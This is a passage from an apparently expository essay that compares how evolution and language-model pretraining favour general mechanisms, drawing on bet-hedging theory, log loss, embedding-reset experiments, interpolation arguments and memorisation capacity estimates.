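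If the model's probabilities equal the lineage's fractions, growth is a constant minus the loss. The loss also splits into two parts:

loss = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ ÷ *q*ᵢ)

The first part is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. No choice of probabilities can reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ for every token and positive otherwise. The best model therefore matches the token frequencies, just as the best lineage matches the frequencies of the conditions.

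*Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny, 2023) traces the biological half of this result to John Kelly's 1956 work on gambling, in which the best long-run strategy is to bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) explains why the average logarithm is the right score for a lineage. Over a long enough period, almost every sequence of environments gives any one lineage the same growth rate, so the lineage with the highest rate almost certainly outnumbers the others.

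In the table's example, 70% of generations are wet, 30% are dry, and survivors double. For the model, "wet" is the next word 70% of the time and "dry" 30%.

| Share prepared for wet, or probability given to "wet" | Growth factor per generation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 100% | Extinction in the first dry generation | Infinite |

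Neither a lineage's growth rate nor a model's loss by itself rewards readiness for cases that never occur. If frost never comes, a lineage that prepares 1% of its offspring for it multiplies by 1% less in every generation. Similarly, a model that gives 1% probability to a word that never comes next raises its loss by about 0.01. If a lineage or a network can handle such cases, the ability must be a by-product of something else, such as limited storage, a bias towards simple solutions, or a shared structure that makes the general method easier to find. This weakens the expectation of general mechanisms as much for evolution as for pretraining.

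Evolution and pretraining differ more over cases that have not occurred yet. A population contains rival types, so when a new condition arrives, a type that happens to cope with it can take over, as the lineages with varied goals did in Parter and colleagues' simulations. Pretraining usually adjusts a single network. Much of the text in each batch is new to the network, so the loss does measure how well it predicts unseen text, but the next training step only reduces the error on that batch. Pretraining therefore has one less route to generality, because there is no rival network to replace one that generalises badly.

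The mathematical match also depends on assumptions, set out by Rivoire and Leibler, that individuals inherit no information about recent conditions, that they all receive the same cues, and that only one type survives in each condition. The last assumption fails for bacteria. Lacoste and colleagues describe cells that either grow, doubling in good times but dying when they meet an antibiotic, or lie dormant, surviving in both conditions without dividing. If a high dose of the antibiotic arrives in 10% of generations, the best proportion of dormant cells is 20% rather than 10%, because dormant cells also survive when there is no antibiotic.

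When being poorly suited to a rare condition is not fatal, a lineage can do best by ignoring that condition. The growth formula in *The fitness value of information* implies that if the wrong type reproduces half as well as the right one, preparing some offspring for a condition is worthwhile only if it occurs in more than a third of generations. Log loss has no such cut-off, because a model does best by giving every token its true probability, however rare the token is. Pretraining therefore gives more weight than natural selection to rare but survivable cases, which is a further reason to expect it to produce broad abilities.

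Pretraining and evolution also differ in how they reward the use of cues. If wet and dry generations are equally common and a cue shared by the whole population is right 80% of the time, the best use of it raises growth by about 21% a generation. This corresponds to the mutual information between cue and condition, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Using the preceding text lowers a model's loss by the same kind of quantity. But if each organism reads the cue separately, with independent errors, 80% of them get it right in every generation and growth rises by 60%. Rivoire and Leibler show that a population can gain more from a cue this way than the usual information limit allows.

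A population can also match the frequencies of different environments even if every member is a specialist, whereas a language model must handle all its training data with one set of weights. The pressure to be broad is therefore stronger on a language model than on an individual animal, although the model could still become broad by learning many separate mechanisms.

The growth rate is a disputed measure of fitness. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) objects that it assumes an infinite future, whereas real lineages live for a finite time, and notes that biologists have struggled to identify adaptive bet-hedging in the wild. A small population may die out long before the best long-run strategy wins, and long wet phases pose this problem for Potts's flexible type. Pretraining avoids this one obstacle to generality that evolution faces, because a network that predicts a batch very badly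 takes a larger corrective step and continues training.

### Successive conditions and shuffled text

Ancestral conditions came one after another, so a lineage could lose its adaptation to woodland during a long dry phase. Pretraining programs usually shuffle their documents, so a network trains on code, news and fiction throughout. This protects earlier solutions from decay, so the network never has to recover a lost skill. Shuffling therefore favours holding many solutions at once over the ability to relearn each one quickly.

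Presenting tasks one after another does not by itself fix this. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of thousands of image tasks, each with two new categories to tell apart. Accuracy fell from as high as 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear network achieves. The networks had gradually lost the ability to learn. The team prevented this by continually giving a few little-used artificial neurons new random weights. Evolution does something similar on a larger scale, since each generation starts with new brains.

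During language-model pretraining in 2023, Yihong Chen and colleagues erased the token embeddings at the network's input every 1,000 steps but kept the rest of the network. The remaining layers could not depend on one particular set of embeddings because they had to work with each new set the network learned.

The team then adapted the network to a new language by training new embeddings on only 5 million tokens of text in that language. The test was to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives average accuracy.

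| Network | English | New languages | New languages, with short retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 86.1% | 53.3% | 37.2% |
| Periodic erasing | 85.1% | 62.7% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score about 33%. Erasing lowered the English score by one point but made the network much easier to adapt, especially when retraining stopped after 5,000 steps instead of 125,000. Like a genome, the layers that weren't erased passed on structure without all the learned content. But the new content was always another language, so this is evidence only that the network was ready for a familiar kind of change.

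In *Dual Process Learning* (2024), Suraj Anand and colleagues used the same method to study in-context learning with tokens that a network had never seen. A network can often predict how a familiar word behaves from what it learned about that word in training, but for a new token it has to rely on context. Anand and colleagues found that this ability to use context appeared early in training and then faded, as in-context learning did in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Erasing the embeddings throughout training preserved the ability but kept the network from memorising common words. Erasing them only in the earlier part of training led the network to use memory for common tokens and context for rare or new ones.

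In 2024, Divyanshu Aggarwal, Ashutosh Sathe and Sunayana Sitaram extended the method to models that, like GPT, predict text from left to right. They reported that erasing embeddings during pretraining helped these models adapt to new languages too. Together the experiments suggest that repeated loss and relearning can favour more reusable mechanisms. Ordinary pretraining lacks this pressure, so there is less reason to expect such mechanisms from it, although developers could add the pressure without losing much performance.

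Changing the order of training data does not always help. Saphra found that starting with a simple task does harm at larger scales, because the network settles on easy patterns and may then memorise the exceptions. A natural example of this approach, which she described to Quanta Magazine, is training on more structured text, such as the *Wall Street Journal*, before switching to messy social-media text. Shuffling has the advantage of including difficult cases from the start.

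### Dense coverage and interpolation

The argument for general mechanisms depends on the assumption that stored examples eventually stop being enough. Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein challenged this assumption in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020). They argued that a system with enough adjustable parameters and a dense enough sample of the world can interpolate, or estimate each new case from similar ones, without finding the rule that produced them. They call this direct fit and think it describes brains as well as artificial networks. In their view, evolution works the same way, since it fits organisms to their surroundings without understanding those surroundings.

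Suppose someone knows the squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and joins the points with straight lines to estimate the squares of the numbers in between. The largest error is 0.25. With a point at every tenth, it is only 0.0025, so anyone who stays within the range gains almost nothing from knowing the rule *y* = *x*². Outside the range, the extra points hardly help. Extending the last line to *x* = 20 gives 290 with whole-number points and 299 with points at every tenth, but the correct answer is 400.

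If pretraining text covers the world this densely, broader data could make general rules less necessary, because fewer questions would fall outside what the data cover. This reverses the storage argument when the network has enough capacity and new cases are close to old ones.

The usual reply is that words can be combined in too many ways for any corpus to cover. If a writer had just 10 reasonable choices at each of 20 words, they could write 10²⁰ different sentences. A corpus of 15 trillion words could include at most about one in 7 million of them. In 2021, Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun showed more generally that when data have more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never lies between the training examples in the strict geometric sense, because the number of examples needed for this grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

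This rules out interpolation between whole sentences but not between the features that a network extracts from them. Two sentences with no words in common may be close together in the network's representation if it represents both as one thing blocking another. If the network interpolates among such features, as a defender of direct fit can say, then most of the generality lies in the features, which the network had to learn. Behnia and colleagues showed that it learns to separate a fact from its setting only when the data vary enough. The reply is therefore a good argument for reusable parts but a weaker one for general rules of reasoning.

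McCoy and colleagues' cipher results fit a mixture of the two, because GPT-4 and o1 decoded probable messages better but could still decode some improbable ones. So dense coverage seems to weaken the pressure to learn general rules for familiar material, but not for rare combinations.

People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. By a common estimate, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has seen some 14,000 times as much text. This comparison exaggerates the gap because children also learn by seeing, touching and acting, but they are still under more pressure than a language model to learn from few examples. Even so, Hasson and colleagues think people build explicit reasoning on top of direct fit, so a system that interpolates need not be limited to interpolation.

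### Energy and parameters

Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated in 2011 that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, or roughly 500 for the 86 billion in a human brain. Natural selection can save some of that energy by removing tissue that is not useful enough to justify what it uses. It favours circuits that serve several purposes in animals with many problems to solve, and small brains in animals that need only a few fixed responses, such as some of the birds that survive harsh winters.

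Training puts no such ongoing penalty on the number of weights in a network. Engineers fix that number before training begins, and leaving some weights unused doesn't lower the loss. Weight decay keeps their values small but doesn't remove connections. There is therefore less reason to expect gradient descent to merge separate mechanisms into one.

Developers do pay for capacity, however, and this limits how much a network can store. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for a given amount of computing, models perform best when the number of weights and the amount of text increase together. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. If that holds at Chinchilla's size, the model could memorise about 250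 billion bits. Storing just two bits for each training token would take 2.8 trillion bits, around 11 times as much.

Morris and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised until their capacity was full. With more data, they memorised less about individual examples and began to generalise. This gives more reason to expect shared mechanisms in models trained on far more text than they can hold, even without any pressure to save energy.

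A brain uses energy for every circuit it maintains, so selection can act against duplicate circuits in a brain of any size. A network loses nothing by storing an answer alongside a general method until it runs short of capacity. A network that is large relative to its training data can therefore keep both, and may use either one depending on the input.
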